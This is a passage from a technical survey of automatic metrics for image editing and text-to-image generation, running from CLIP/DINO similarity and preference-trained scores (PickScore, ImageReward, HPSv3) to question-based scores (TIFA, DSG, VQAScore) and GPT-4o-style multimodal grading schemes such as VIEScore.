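A stronger judge still has this bias if it marks only preservation. Mao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for separate marks out of 10 for following the instruction and for leaving the rest of the image unchanged. On one benchmark, the editor OmniGen had the highest preservation mark (8.94) but only 3.46 for following instructions. They therefore also report the harmonic mean of the two marks, which is low whenever either mark is low. On this measure, OmniGen scored 3.50 and OpenAI's GPT-4o image editor scored 8.90.

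### Two scores trace a trade-off

Papers on editing usually report both a preservation score and a score for the requested change. *Emu Edit* (2023), for example, measures preservation with the CLIP image score, DINO similarity and pixel distance, and the requested change with the directional and text scores. Together, the two kinds of score reveal an editor that does nothing, but they often don't show which of two working editors is better.

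Brooks and colleagues call the image and directional scores "competing metrics". InstructPix2Pix has a setting for how closely the result should follow the source, and they varied it from 1.0 to 2.2 to get a curve of score pairs. The curve lay above SDEdit's, meaning that InstructPix2Pix kept more of the source for the same directional score, which is a fair basis for preferring it on these measures. But many papers report only one point per editor. If one editor scores 0.90 for similarity and 0.10 for direction, and another scores 0.85 and 0.14, the second may be better or may just be set to follow the source less closely.

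The same conflict appears in subject-driven generation. *BLIP-Diffusion* (2023) describes two extremes. A model that copies its reference photographs gets high image scores and a low text score, while an ordinary generator that has never seen the subject gets low image scores and a high text score. In *Powerful and Flexible* (2024), rewarding DreamBooth for DINO similarity during training raised its DINO score from 0.694 to 0.723 but lowered its text score from 0.282 to 0.270. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much a user values likeness to the subject.

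Adding the image and text scores together weights them implicitly, without settling how much each should count. Suppose an untouched photograph has an image score of 1.00 and a text score of 0.24, while a good edit has 0.85 and 0.30. The untouched photograph gets the higher total, 1.24 to 1.15, because image scores vary over a wider range. Kim and colleagues first rescaled the scores to a common range and tried many weightings, but combining them still often reduced agreement with people.

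Another option is to require the same image to show the requested edit and resemble the original. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About Emotion Editing*, Zhan, Gu and Fang (2026) count an edit as successful only if a classifier detects the requested emotion and DINO similarity is at least 0.80. InstructPix2Pix had the highest average DINO similarity of eight editors, at 0.948, but hit the target emotion only 53.5% of the time. Their own editor met both requirements in 83% of 400 cases, which they had selected after the fact. The rankings depend on the cut-off and the encoder. InstructPix2Pix led at the strictest cut-offs, and it ranked only sixth of the eight on the CLIP image score.

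### A test with three candidates

*Balancing Preservation and Modification* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested these biases. For each source image and instruction, it used a metric to choose among three pictures: a good edit that people had selected, an over-preserved picture and an over-modified one. The over-preserved picture was the source with random noise added, and the over-modified one came from a text-to-image generator given only the instruction. Random guessing would pick the good edit a third of the time.

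| Metric | Chose over-preserved | Chose over-modified | Chose good edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP image score | 87% | 0% | 13% |
| DINO similarity | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| CLIPScore | 4% | 83% | 13% |
| CLIPScore + CLIP image score | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 14% | 78% |
| BPM | 12% | 1% | 87% |

The CLIP image score and CLIPScore each picked the good edit 13% of the time, well below chance, and they failed in opposite directions. Combined, they reached 44%, modestly above chance. GPT-4o did far better, but the noise may have helped it, because a grader that is sensitive to image quality can reject a noisy picture without detecting that the requested edit is missing.

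The percentages depend on how the researchers make the bad candidates. In an earlier, similar test, Kim and colleagues used a slight alteration of the source as the over-preserved candidate. The CLIP image score was highest for the good edit in 28% of cases on TEdBench but 81% on MagicBrush, where edits usually affect a small area. The DINO score was highest for the good edit in under 1% of the MagicBrush cases, perhaps because DINO's training makes it insensitive to slight alterations. If the over-preserved candidate were an exact copy of the source, neither score could ever rank a real edit above it.

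### Scoring the edited region separately

BPM, the metric that Li and colleagues propose, applies different standards to different parts of the picture. For "replace the clock with a street sign", it works as follows:

1. A language model reads the instruction and names the old object (clock) and the new one (street sign). It also states whether the object's size or position should change.
2. Detection and segmentation models locate the clock in the source and the sign in the result.
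3. Simple rules give 0 or 1 for size and 0 or 1 for position. Here both should stay roughly the same.
4. The directional score compares only the cropped objects, using their names in place of full captions.
5. A pixel-by-pixel comparison covers everything outside both objects, and less difference means a higher preservation score.

BPM rescales the results of steps 4 and 5, adds them, and gives the sum a weight of 0.7 in the final score. The size and position marks get the other 0.3. An untouched photograph still gets full marks for preservation, but it should lose marks in step 4, where the unchanged background can no longer make up for the missing sign.

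BPM relies on every step working. Li and colleagues checked 100 cases by hand and judged that it had located the edited region correctly in 97 of them. The language model isn't given the picture, so it failed on "Could it be eggs?", where the meaning of "it" is clear only from the picture. The pixel comparison also doesn't allow for side effects. When InstructPix2Pix added a city skyline to a photograph of a lake, it also added the skyline's reflection in the water. BPM would probably count that reflection as damage if it fell outside the detected object.

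Kim and colleagues' metric, AugCLIP, uses the whole image and estimates where an ideal edit would lie in CLIP's embedding space. GPT-4V lists visual attributes of the source and the target, and AugCLIP finds a boundary that separates the embeddings of the two lists. The ideal edit is the source embedding plus the smallest shift that reaches the target's side of the boundary. The score is the cosine similarity between this point and the actual edit's embedding. AugCLIP identified the good edit in 57% of TEdBench cases and 89% of MagicBrush cases, compared with 35% and 60% for the directional score.

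### Different encoders under the same name

Papers report "CLIP-I" scores from different CLIP models, so the label alone does not identify the model. *DreamMatcher* (2024) and *BLIP-Diffusion* use CLIP ViT-B/32, while Kim and colleagues use ViT-B/16, which divides the image into smaller patches. Li and colleagues call theirs "CLIP-ViT 14/B", which matches no version that OpenAI released. For DINO similarity, DreamBooth uses a small version of the original DINO, and *ADIEE* uses its successor, DINOv2. As with the text score, numbers from different encoders are not comparable.

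The names of the scores vary too. "CLIP-D" usually means the directional score, but *Text Guided Image Editing with Automatic Concept Locating and Forgetting* (2024) uses it for a score that compares the edited image's similarity to a reference edit with its similarity to the source image.

Published scores for DreamBooth itself show how far the numbers can drift. *DreamBlend* (2024) and *Powerful and Flexible* both include it as a baseline:

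| Paper reporting DreamBooth's scores | DINO similarity | CLIP image score | CLIP text score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruiz and colleagues, Stable Diffusion version | 0.668 | 0.803 | 0.305 |
| *Powerful and Flexible* | 0.694 | 0.762 | 0.282 |
| *DreamBlend* | 0.659 | 0.805 | 0.296 |

Different encoders, training settings or generator versions could explain part of this. The CLIP image scores differ by up to 0.043, nearly twice the gap between DreamBooth and Textual Inversion in the original paper. Someone who compared Textual Inversion's 0.780 from that paper with DreamBooth's 0.762 from *Powerful and Flexible* would wrongly rank Textual Inversion higher. To compare methods fairly, a team has to score all the outputs itself, with the same encoder and test images.

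## Scores trained on human choices and scores built from questions

CLIP was not trained to predict which of two images people prefer, and its training did little to reward matching every detail of a prompt. Preference-trained scores come from CLIP or a similar model trained further on people's choices between images. Question-based scores have a vision model answer questions about whether the image shows what the prompt asks for.

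### Training on choices between two images

Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, collected choices through a web app. A user typed a prompt, saw two generated images, and picked the better one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one and asked again. The researchers used these choices to train PickScore, which has the same structure as CLIP. Its score s is the usual cosine multiplied by a learned factor. The two scores give a predicted probability that the user prefers image 1:

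p̂₁ = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂))

The loss compares this prediction with the user's choice:

loss = p₁ log(p₁/p̂₁) + p₂ log(p₂/p̂₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are 1 and 0 if the user chose image 1, 0 and 1 if the user chose image 2, and ½ each for a tie. A term with p = 0 counts as zero. Suppose the factor is 100 and the cosines are 0.23 and 0.22. The scores are then 23 and 22, and the predicted probability for image 1 is 73%. The loss is 0.31 if the user chose image 1, 1.31 if the user chose image 2, and 0.12 for a tie.

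The loss depends only on the difference between the two images' scores, and both images always come from the same prompt, so training doesn't make scores comparable across prompts. An image that scores 22 for one prompt may be better than an image that scores 23 for another.

The formula resembles the one used to train CLIP, but the alternatives are much harder to tell apart because both images are attempts at the same prompt. When Kirstain and colleagues also included the other images in the training batch as wrong answers, which is closer to CLIP's original task, accuracy fell from 70.5% to 65.2%.

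Kirstain and colleagues measured accuracy on 500 held-out choices, with half a point when either the user or the judge, but not both, declared a tie. Random guessing scored 56.8%, the CLIP model that PickScore started from scored 60.8%, and PickScore scored 70.5%. Human experts scored 68.0%, so the researchers call PickScore "superhuman". The experts were the researchers' friends and colleagues, and they didn't know what the user had in mind when writing the prompt. Sampling error could also explain the 2.5-point lead, since the test included only 500 choices. PickScore's lead over CLIP is more convincing, and it also appears when they are used to rank generators. Across 45 versions of four generators, PickScore's ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with ratings based on users' choices, compared with 0.31 for CLIP.

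### Four collections of choices

For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) hired annotators to rank four to nine images per prompt. Each ranking gives several pairs, and the loss for a pair is PickScore's loss without the option of a tie. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) collected more choices, from a wider range of generators, to train HPSv2. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) extended that collection with images from newer generators and high-quality photographs.

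| Score | Choices collected | Who chose | Source of the images | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 136,892 | Hired annotators | Stable Diffusion | BLIP |
| PickScore | 583,747 for training | 4,375 users of the web app | Stable Diffusion 2.1, variants of Stable Diffusion XL, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 | CLIP ViT-H/14 |
| HPSv2 | 798,090 | 57 hired annotators and checkers | Nine generators and COCO photographs | CLIP ViT-H/14 |
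| HPSv3 | 1.17 million | Hired annotators, 9 to 19 per pair, and Midjourney users | 16 generators and photographs | Qwen2-VL-7B |

HPSv2's training images came from four of its nine generators, plus the photographs. Wu and colleagues kept the other five generators for testing. They also had ChatGPT rewrite prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of users' prompts, because many consisted largely of style words. About 15% of the original prompts named the artist Greg Rutkowski, and 28.5% mentioned the website ArtStation. A generator that had never seen these words in training would have been at an unfair disadvantage.

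### From CLIP to language-model backbones

ImageReward is built on BLIP, which, unlike CLIP, can use the image while it processes the text. When Xu, Liu and colleagues trained both models on their annotators' rankings, BLIP reached an accuracy of 65.1% and CLIP 63.0%. BLIP trained on rankings for 1,000 prompts did slightly better than CLIP trained on rankings for 8,000.

HPSv3 replaces CLIP with Qwen2-VL, an open language model that accepts images. It adds a small network that turns the model's internal features into a mean and a spread of possible scores for each image, instead of a single score. The predicted probability that people prefer one image to another averages over these possible scores, so an uncertain score moves the prediction towards 50%. This is meant to limit the damage from pairs that annotators labelled inconsistently.

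Nearly all of the improvement comes from using a larger model. On HPSv3's own test pairs, a CLIP model trained under the same conditions scored 63.5%, the two-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL scored 66.3%, and the seven-billion-parameter version scored 76.9%. Without the spread, the largest model still scored 76.3%. The two-billion-parameter version did worse than CLIP on all three older test sets, so size clearly mattered. EditReward later applied preference training to edited images.

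### What a preference-trained score inherits

The instructions given to annotators affect what the scores reward. Xu, Liu and colleagues told annotators that fidelity (realistic, well-formed objects) and harmlessness usually matter more than prompt alignment. Wu and colleagues told theirs to rank an attractive, well-formed image above a badly distorted one, even if the distorted one matched the prompt better. For the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head", for example, a clean picture of a cat with elf ears rather than horns should rank above a blurry, malformed one. A score trained on such rankings is a poor test of whether a generator follows instructions. PickScore's users had no such guidelines, yet Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore sometimes scored a prettier image above one closer to the prompt.

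PickScore may also have learned to give vivid images higher scores. The people whose choices it was trained on usually preferred images made at a high guidance scale, a setting that tends to make colours stronger. When Ma and colleagues used PickScore to select the best image over several rounds of refinement, the results were oversaturated.

Pooling many people's choices also hides differences between them. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits separate preferences for each of the 631 Pick-a-Pic users with the most recorded choices, whereas a single score rates an image the same for all of them. HPSv3 leaves out much of the disagreement among its hired annotators because it was trained only on pairs where their agreement passed a 95% confidence level.

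The scores also depend on the generators that produced their training images. Ma and colleagues tested several scores on the pairs collected for each of the four:

| Accuracy (%) on pairs collected for | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-H/14, no preference training | 57.1 | 60.8 | 65.1 | 48.6 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
| PickScore | 61.6 | 70.5 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
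| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |

PickScore beats HPSv2 by 6.7 points on PickScore's own test pairs but loses to it by 3.5 points on HPSv2's. On the newest pairs, which include images from recent generators, all the 2023 scores are below 66%, and plain CLIP does no better than chance. HPSv3 beats the other scores in the table on all four sets, although MPS, another preference-trained score that isn't in the table, did slightly better on ImageReward's pairs (67.5%). HPSv3 has an advantage on at least two of the sets because its data extends HPSv2's. It may have one on the others too, because Ma and colleagues trained it on 1.5 million pairs, more than the 1.17 million in their collection, so some training pairs probably came from older datasets.

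Accuracy also depends on how different the two images are. HPSv2 matched people's choices on 98.8% of pairs comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with the much weaker GLIDE, but on only 72.0% of pairs comparing it with Stable Diffusion 1.4. People also agreed with each other far less on the second comparison (65.2%, versus 93.1% on the first). When a team compares two versions of its own generator, HPSv2's accuracy is likely to be closer to 72%.

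The same problem affects rankings of whole generators. HPSv3's ranking on its own benchmark had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the human ranking. But the generators' average scores on that benchmark range from −0.24 for Stable Diffusion 2.0 to 10.55 for Kolors, and the top four are within 0.3 points of each other. In Liang and colleagues' comparison of 16 generators on aesthetics alone, HPSv3's correlation was only 0.24.

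### TIFA turns the prompt into a quiz

A preference-trained score doesn't say what is wrong with an image. Question-based scores do, because each question concerns a particular part of the prompt. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, score an image in four steps:

1. GPT-3, a language model, lists the elements of the prompt, such as objects, colours, numbers and actions.
2. It writes two questions about each element. For "three" in "a photo of three dogs", these are "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?", with answer choices for both.
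3. A second language model answers the questions using only the prompt. TIFA discards any question on which the two models disagree.
4. A vision model answers the remaining questions using only the image. The score is the share it gets right.

Hu and colleagues tested TIFA on 800 images that five generators had made from 160 prompts. Two people rated each image from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the text. TIFA's Spearman correlation with the average rating was 0.60, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore. The rating guidelines may have helped TIFA, because annotators were told to count missing or wrong elements, which is close to what TIFA does.

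The TIFA score also depends on the vision model. With the weakest of five models, the correlation fell to 0.49, still well above CLIPScore's. The best, mPLUG, agreed with human answers on 84.5% of questions in a separate check. Hu and colleagues warn that such models may do worse on anime and abstract art. TIFA is fast enough for a benchmark but too slow to be practical for filtering billions of images. With mPLUG, it took about 1.6 seconds per image, roughly a hundred times as long as CLIPScore took in Hessel and colleagues' test on different hardware.

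### Skipping questions that no longer make sense

TIFA's questions can overlap or depend on each other. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a prompt for a blue motorcycle. "Is there a motorcycle?" and "what type of vehicle is this?" test the same thing, so the motorcycle counts twice. "Is there a blue motorcycle?" tests both the object and its color, so a "no" doesn't show which is wrong. A vision model's answers can also be inconsistent, such as "no" to whether there is a motorcycle and then "yes" to whether the motorcycle is blue. TIFA would give the image a point for the second answer.

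DSG breaks the prompt into the smallest statements that can be true or false on their own. A language model lists these statements, turns each into a yes-or-no question, and records which statements depend on others. For example, "the motorcycle is blue" depends on "there is a motorcycle". If the vision model answers "no" when asked whether there is a motorcycle, DSG skips the question about its colour and any others that depend on there being one.

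Experts checked the questions for 30 prompts and judged that 96.5% of DSG's questions asked about a single fact, compared with 78.5% of TIFA's. They judged 97.5% of DSG's questions to be free of duplication, compared with 65.4% of TIFA's. The questions covered every statement that human annotators had found in those prompts. The score can still be wrong if the vision model misreads the picture. If the model wrongly answers "no" about the motorcycle, DSG also drops every question that depends on that answer.

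### One question or many

VQAScore doesn't split the prompt at all. It asks a vision model "Does this image show [prompt]?" and uses the probability that the model assigns to the answer "Yes":

VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, question containing the whole prompt)

This method doesn't need a question writer, and it preserves the model's uncertainty, which TIFA discards when it marks each answer right or wrong. However, the model has to check every detail at once, and a low score doesn't show which detail is missing.

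Soft-TIFA combines the two approaches. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, designed it for a benchmark whose prompts they built from templates. They call each object, attribute, count and relation in a prompt an atom. Soft-TIFA asks one question per atom and averages the probabilities of the N right answers:

arithmetic version = (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_N) / N

geometric version = (P₁ × P₂ × … × P_N)^(1/N)

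The arithmetic version estimates how many of the parts are right. The geometric version penalises a single bad part more heavily, so it is closer to measuring whether the whole image is right.

Take the prompt "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep", which has five atoms. Suppose image A shows three pink pigs standing beside a sheep. Image B shows them in mid-leap, but it's hard to tell whether they are going over the sheep or past it. All the probabilities in this table are invented:

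| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer: pigs | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Pink | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Three | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Sheep | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Jumping over | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Probability of "Yes" for the whole prompt | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| **TIFA** | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| **VQAScore** | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| **Soft-TIFA, arithmetic** | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| **Soft-TIFA, geometric** | 0.61 | 0.82 |

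TIFA would ask ten questions, two for each element. If the vision model gets only the two questions about jumping wrong for each image, both images score 8/10, although B is much closer to the prompt. The other three scores rank B higher. If an image had no sheep, DSG would skip the question about jumping over it.

Even the geometric version is lenient. Image A plainly fails the prompt but still scores 0.61, because taking the fifth root reduces the penalty. With ten atoms, nine scoring 0.95 and one scoring 0.10, the result would be 0.76. This may be partly why Soft-TIFA gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image an average of 44.6 out of 100, when people judged only 31.0% of its images fully correct.

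### How the scores compare

Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, compared 12 metrics with human ratings of 2,400 image-prompt pairs. The prompts covered eight categories of composition, such as giving objects the right colours or placing them correctly. The table gives Spearman correlations for five of the metrics and the best result among all 12:

| Category | CLIPScore | ImageReward | TIFA | DSG | VQAScore | Best of the 12 |
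|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.68 | DA Score, 0.77 |
| Shape | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.41 | ImageReward, 0.52 |
| Texture | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.70 | ImageReward, 0.73 |
| Position in two dimensions | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.53 | VQAScore, 0.53 |
| Position in three dimensions | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.34 | DSG, 0.43 |
| Other relations, such as holding | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.50 | HPS, 0.54 |
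| Number of objects | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.47 | TIFA, 0.53 |
| Complex prompts | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.64 | VQAScore, 0.64 |

No metric leads in every category. DA Score, which checks whether each object has its required attributes, is best on colour but weak on position. HPS, the predecessor of HPSv2, leads on relations such as holding but is worse than CLIPScore on colour. Some of these leads are too small to mean much, since there are only about 300 images per category on average. In three-dimensional position, for example, DSG scores 0.427 and two other metrics score 0.416. VQAScore has the highest unweighted average over the eight categories, at 0.53, followed by ImageReward at 0.51.

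PickScore had a lower correlation than CLIPScore in seven of the eight categories. Training on human choices therefore doesn't guarantee a better measure of prompt alignment, which is unsurprising if people often chose the more beautiful image. ImageReward did much better, even though its annotators were also told to put fidelity first.

Kasaei and colleagues also found that question-based scores often bunch near 1. Such scores are useful for rejecting bad images but not for picking the best of several good ones.

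All the images came from older generators: Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, and four methods from 2022 and 2023 for improving composition. ImageReward was trained on Stable Diffusion images, so this test may favour it. The correlations may not hold for current generators, whose mistakes are rarer and often subtler.

Kamath and colleagues used newer images as well. They created GenEval 2 after finding that the automated scores of its predecessor, GenEval, had drifted away from human judgement. Annotators ticked off the correct atoms in images from eight generators, and an image counted as correct only if every atom was. The table gives the AUROC of three scores, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect:

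| Vision model that answers the questions | TIFA | VQAScore | Soft-TIFA, geometric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 89.8 | 87.0 | 93.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 90.0 | 88.1 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | 91.6 | 92.4 | 94.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.6 | 91.2 | 90.6 |

With the open model Qwen3-VL, Soft-TIFA agrees best with people, and all three scores do better than with GPT-4o. Splitting the prompt helps with every Qwen model, but with GPT-4o the single question works slightly better. The researchers note that OpenAI doesn't disclose exactly what GPT-4o's reported probabilities represent, which makes this exception hard to interpret.

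The test suits Soft-TIFA particularly well because the metric's questions come from the same templates as the prompts, and the human labels use the same atoms. For an ordinary prompt, a language model would have to write the questions and might leave something out. The high figures also partly reflect differences between prompts. People judged 58% of Gemini's images correct for prompts with three atoms but only 4% for prompts with ten, so a judge can raise its AUROC just by giving lower scores to images for prompts with more atoms. Choosing the best of several images for one prompt is harder, because the number of atoms is the same for all of them.

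Soft-TIFA's clearest weakness is in judging actions such as chasing and jumping over. On images from the four strongest generators, it gave actions an average score of 31.4 out of 100, while people marked 65.0% of them correct. Images that correctly show pigs jumping over a sheep may therefore score much lower than they should.

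## How GPT-4o and other multimodal models grade images

The same multimodal model can grade a generated image, an edit, or how closely an image resembles a particular dog, given different written instructions for each task. It doesn't need training on human preferences or a fixed set of questions. The score depends on the wording of the instructions, the version of the model, and the program that converts the model's reply into a number.

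### From the request to the score

Suppose GPT-4o has to grade an editor's attempt to turn a blue car red. A program sends GPT-4o one request containing the source image, the edited image, the instruction and the grading rules.

A multimodal model typically divides each image into patches, turns the patches into vectors, and puts these in one sequence with the words of the prompt. This lets it relate any word to any part of the images, which CLIP cannot do because it encodes text and images separately. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's image encoder, but its developer documentation describes how the service resizes images. At the high-detail setting, the service shrinks a large image until its shorter side is 768 pixels, then covers it with tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. Each tile counts as 170 tokens, plus 85 for the image as a whole, so a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image needs four tiles and 765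 tokens. A face 100 pixels wide in that image is 75 pixels wide after shrinking, compared with 22 in the small version of CLIP.

The grading rules specify what the model should mark and what the marks mean. *VIEScore* defines only the two ends of each scale. For the success of an edit, 0 means the image doesn't follow the instruction at all and 10 means it follows it perfectly, so the model has to decide what a 6 means. *TextEditBench* (Gui, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for editing the words in images, defines every mark from 0 to 5 and includes examples. If the instruction is to change "Sale" to "Sold Out", its prompt gives "Sold out" a 4 for text accuracy and "Sold Oat" a 3.

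Written examples are safer than example images in a grading prompt. When *VIEScore* added a graded example with its pictures to the prompt, GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings of visual quality fell from 0.34 to 0.12. The models' explanations showed that they were confusing the example with the images they had to grade.

The order of the score and explanation in the reply also matters. A language model writes in order, so a score given first cannot draw on the explanation that follows, and the explanation may then justify a score already given. *VIEScore* says its method produces the explanation first, but the reply format in its prompt puts the score first, as does TextEditBench's. *RS-RIE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for editing satellite and aerial images, puts the reason before the final score in its reply format. The order probably matters less for newer models that work through a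 problem in hidden text before they reply.

Finally, the program extracts the score. This can fail because the model may refuse the request or ignore the format. GPT-4V refused to grade images that resembled real people, and *VIEScore* dropped those replies. BLIP-2, an older open model, followed the format but gave every image zero. Recent models can also fail. In *VIEScore2* (2026), GPT-5.6-terra returned valid scores for only 554 of 700 examples. Dropping the failures can bias an average. For example, if a grader refuses mainly pictures of people, the average will leave out many images that could contain malformed faces or hands.

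### VIEScore's formula

*VIEScore* makes two requests per image, one for semantic consistency and one for perceptual quality. Every mark runs from 0 to 10. The marks for semantic consistency depend on the task:

| Task | Marks for semantic consistency |
|---|---|
| Text-to-image generation | Following the prompt |
| Editing by instruction | Success of the edit; absence of over-editing |
| Subject-driven generation | Following the prompt; likeness to the subject |
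| Combining two subjects | Following the prompt; likeness to the first subject; likeness to the second |

Over-editing means changing more than the instruction required. Higher scores mean less over-editing, from 0 for an image completely different from the original to 10 for a minimal but effective edit.

The model always gives two marks for perceptual quality, one for naturalness (plausible shadows, lighting and distances) and one for the absence of artifacts such as distortions, watermarks and blurred faces. For this request, it receives only the finished image. When GPT-4V also received the source image and instruction, its quality marks for edits agreed with people's only about half as well.

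The overall score combines the lowest mark from each group:

overall = √(lowest semantic mark × lowest quality mark)

Suppose the editor has made the car convincingly red but has also replaced the street behind it. GPT-4o gives 8 for success and 3 for over-editing, so semantic consistency is 3. It gives 9 for naturalness and 7 for artifacts, so perceptual quality is 7. The overall score is √(3 × 7) = √21, or about 4.6. A plain average of the four marks would be 6.75, a score that fits a decent edit.

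Taking the minimum follows ImagenHub's rule that an image must meet every condition. An untouched photograph, which should get 0 for success and 10 for avoiding over-editing, therefore scores zero overall.

Using the minimum also has drawbacks. It ignores every mark except the lowest, so an edit with marks of 8 and 3 scores the same as one with 3 and 3. It also turns random errors into a downward bias. If two marks both have a true value of 8 and independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the lower one averages about 7.4. With three marks, the lowest averages about 7.2. Scores for combining two subjects would therefore be slightly lower than scores for editing, even if the images were equally good.

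### Success and over-editing

Several later protocols keep *VIEScore*'s marks but combine them differently. *OmniEdit* (Wei, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to grade edits with a prompt modelled on *VIEScore*'s, and kept those that scored at least 9 as training data for an editing model. Mao and colleagues take their two marks from *OmniEdit* and combine them with a harmonic mean, which for marks a and b is 2ab/(a + b), or 0 if either mark is 0.

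*SpatialFlow-GRPO* (2026) introduces MultiEditBench, which tests instructions containing two to five edits. It follows *VIEScore* in most respects but takes the ordinary average of success and over-editing. The choice of rule makes a large difference for the car with the wrong street:

| Rule for combining 8 and 3 | Result |
|---|---|
| Minimum (*VIEScore*) | 3 |
| Harmonic mean (Mao and colleagues) | 4.4 |
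| Ordinary average (MultiEditBench) | 5.5 |

If the perceptual quality is 7, MultiEditBench's rule gives an overall score of 6.2 instead of 4.6. A paper that reports "VIEScore" should therefore state how it combined the marks. *SketchAssist* (2025), for example, states that it takes the minimum within each group, then the geometric mean for each image, then the average over all images.

Mao and colleagues also compute the harmonic mean for each edit before averaging, which gave OmniGen a score of only 3.50. Taking the harmonic mean of its average marks, 3.46 and 8.94, would have given about 5.0. Many of its edits presumably failed outright and scored near zero, however well they preserved the photograph.

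Mao and colleagues' score has no separate mark for visual quality, so an edit with visible artifacts can score well unless GPT-4o counts them in the other marks. Their prompt also sets the success mark to 0 if the object in the instruction is missing from the original image. Taken literally, this rule would fail almost every instruction to add something, but their larger editor averaged 8.9 for success on additions. GPT-4o evidently didn't apply the rule literally, so putting a rule in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model grades by it.

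### The schemes in GEdit-Bench and ImgEdit

*Step1X-Edit* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduced GEdit-Bench, a set of 606 editing requests based on ones that people had posted online. It uses *VIEScore*'s scheme, with one set of scores from a GPT model and another from the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B, so that others can reproduce the results. The GPT model is given as GPT-4.1 in the paper's table captions but as GPT-4o in its text. Later papers, including *VIBE* (2026), use GPT-4.1.

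*ImgEdit* (2025) includes a benchmark with 734 basic test cases. According to Mao and colleagues, its official protocol uses GPT-4o to score instruction following, editing quality and preservation of detail from 1 to 5, then averages the scores. *VIBE* also says it uses the original protocol, but names GPT-4.1 as the grader.

### Single scores, pairs, references and checklists

Scoring each image separately is the simplest format, and the number of requests grows only linearly with the number of images. Scores can also show that all the candidates are bad. But the model has to apply the same standard across thousands of separate requests, and it may give the same score to edits that differ visibly.

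In a pairwise comparison, the model receives two candidates for the same task and chooses the better one. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *GEditBench v2*, use this format because it matched human judgments better than single scores did for all four models they tested. They also argue that graders trained to give single scores tend to rate unfamiliar edits alike. The disadvantage is that a full comparison of n editors needs n(n − 1)/2 pairs per test case, or 120 pairs for their 16 editors and 144,000 for all 1,200 cases. Adding a seventeenth editor takes only 16 more pairs per case.

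Jiang and colleagues turn these choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates a strength for each editor and uses the difference between two strengths to predict how often one beats the other. They convert the strengths to Elo ratings, as used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. For following instructions, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 scored 1,260 and Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 1,126. That 134-point lead corresponds to winning about 68% of comparisons, ignoring ties, but it doesn't show whether either editor is good enough for a given job.

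The model may also favour whichever candidate comes first. Jiang and colleagues randomly swapped the two images half the time when testing the format, and *PlaySyn* (2026), a study of creative edits, randomises which candidate appears on the left. Random ordering balances the bias across many pairs but doesn't correct any single choice. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) swaps the candidates while keeping the prompt the same, which reveals the choices that depend on position.

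A program can also send more than two candidates at once. *EditAgent* (2026) puts all the candidates for an edit side by side in one request, and this method picked a usable edit more often than grading them separately. It works well for choosing the best of several attempts, but using it for a leaderboard with many editors would require very large requests.

A reference image gives the grader an example of a correct result. Professional annotators made one for about 58% of TextEditBench's 1,196 cases, and for these GPT-4o receives the source image, the edited image and the reference. References work well for text, where a sign should have one exact wording. For an instruction such as "make the garden more inviting", a reference could lead the grader to penalise good edits that look different from it. References also take a lot of work, because a person has to make each one.

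TextEditBench gives GPT-4o a written hint when the right result takes some reasoning. If an instruction postpones an event by four days, for instance, the hint can explain which date should appear, so GPT-4o only has to check for that date. But a mistake in the hint would make GPT-4o mark correct edits as wrong.

A checklist replaces the mark with several yes-or-no questions and, like the question-based scores, shows what is wrong. However, it counts slight and serious faults the same and misses anything the questions leave out. The shortest version is a single pass-or-fail verdict, which *EditAgent* gets from the open model Qwen3.8-27B. This verdict can filter out failed edits but cannot rank the successful ones.

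### Whether the same image gets the same score

A language model generates a reply by repeatedly choosing the next token at random, according to probabilities that it computes. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. If z is the model's raw score for a token and T is the temperature, then:

probability of a token = exp(z/T) / Σ exp(z/T), summed over all tokens

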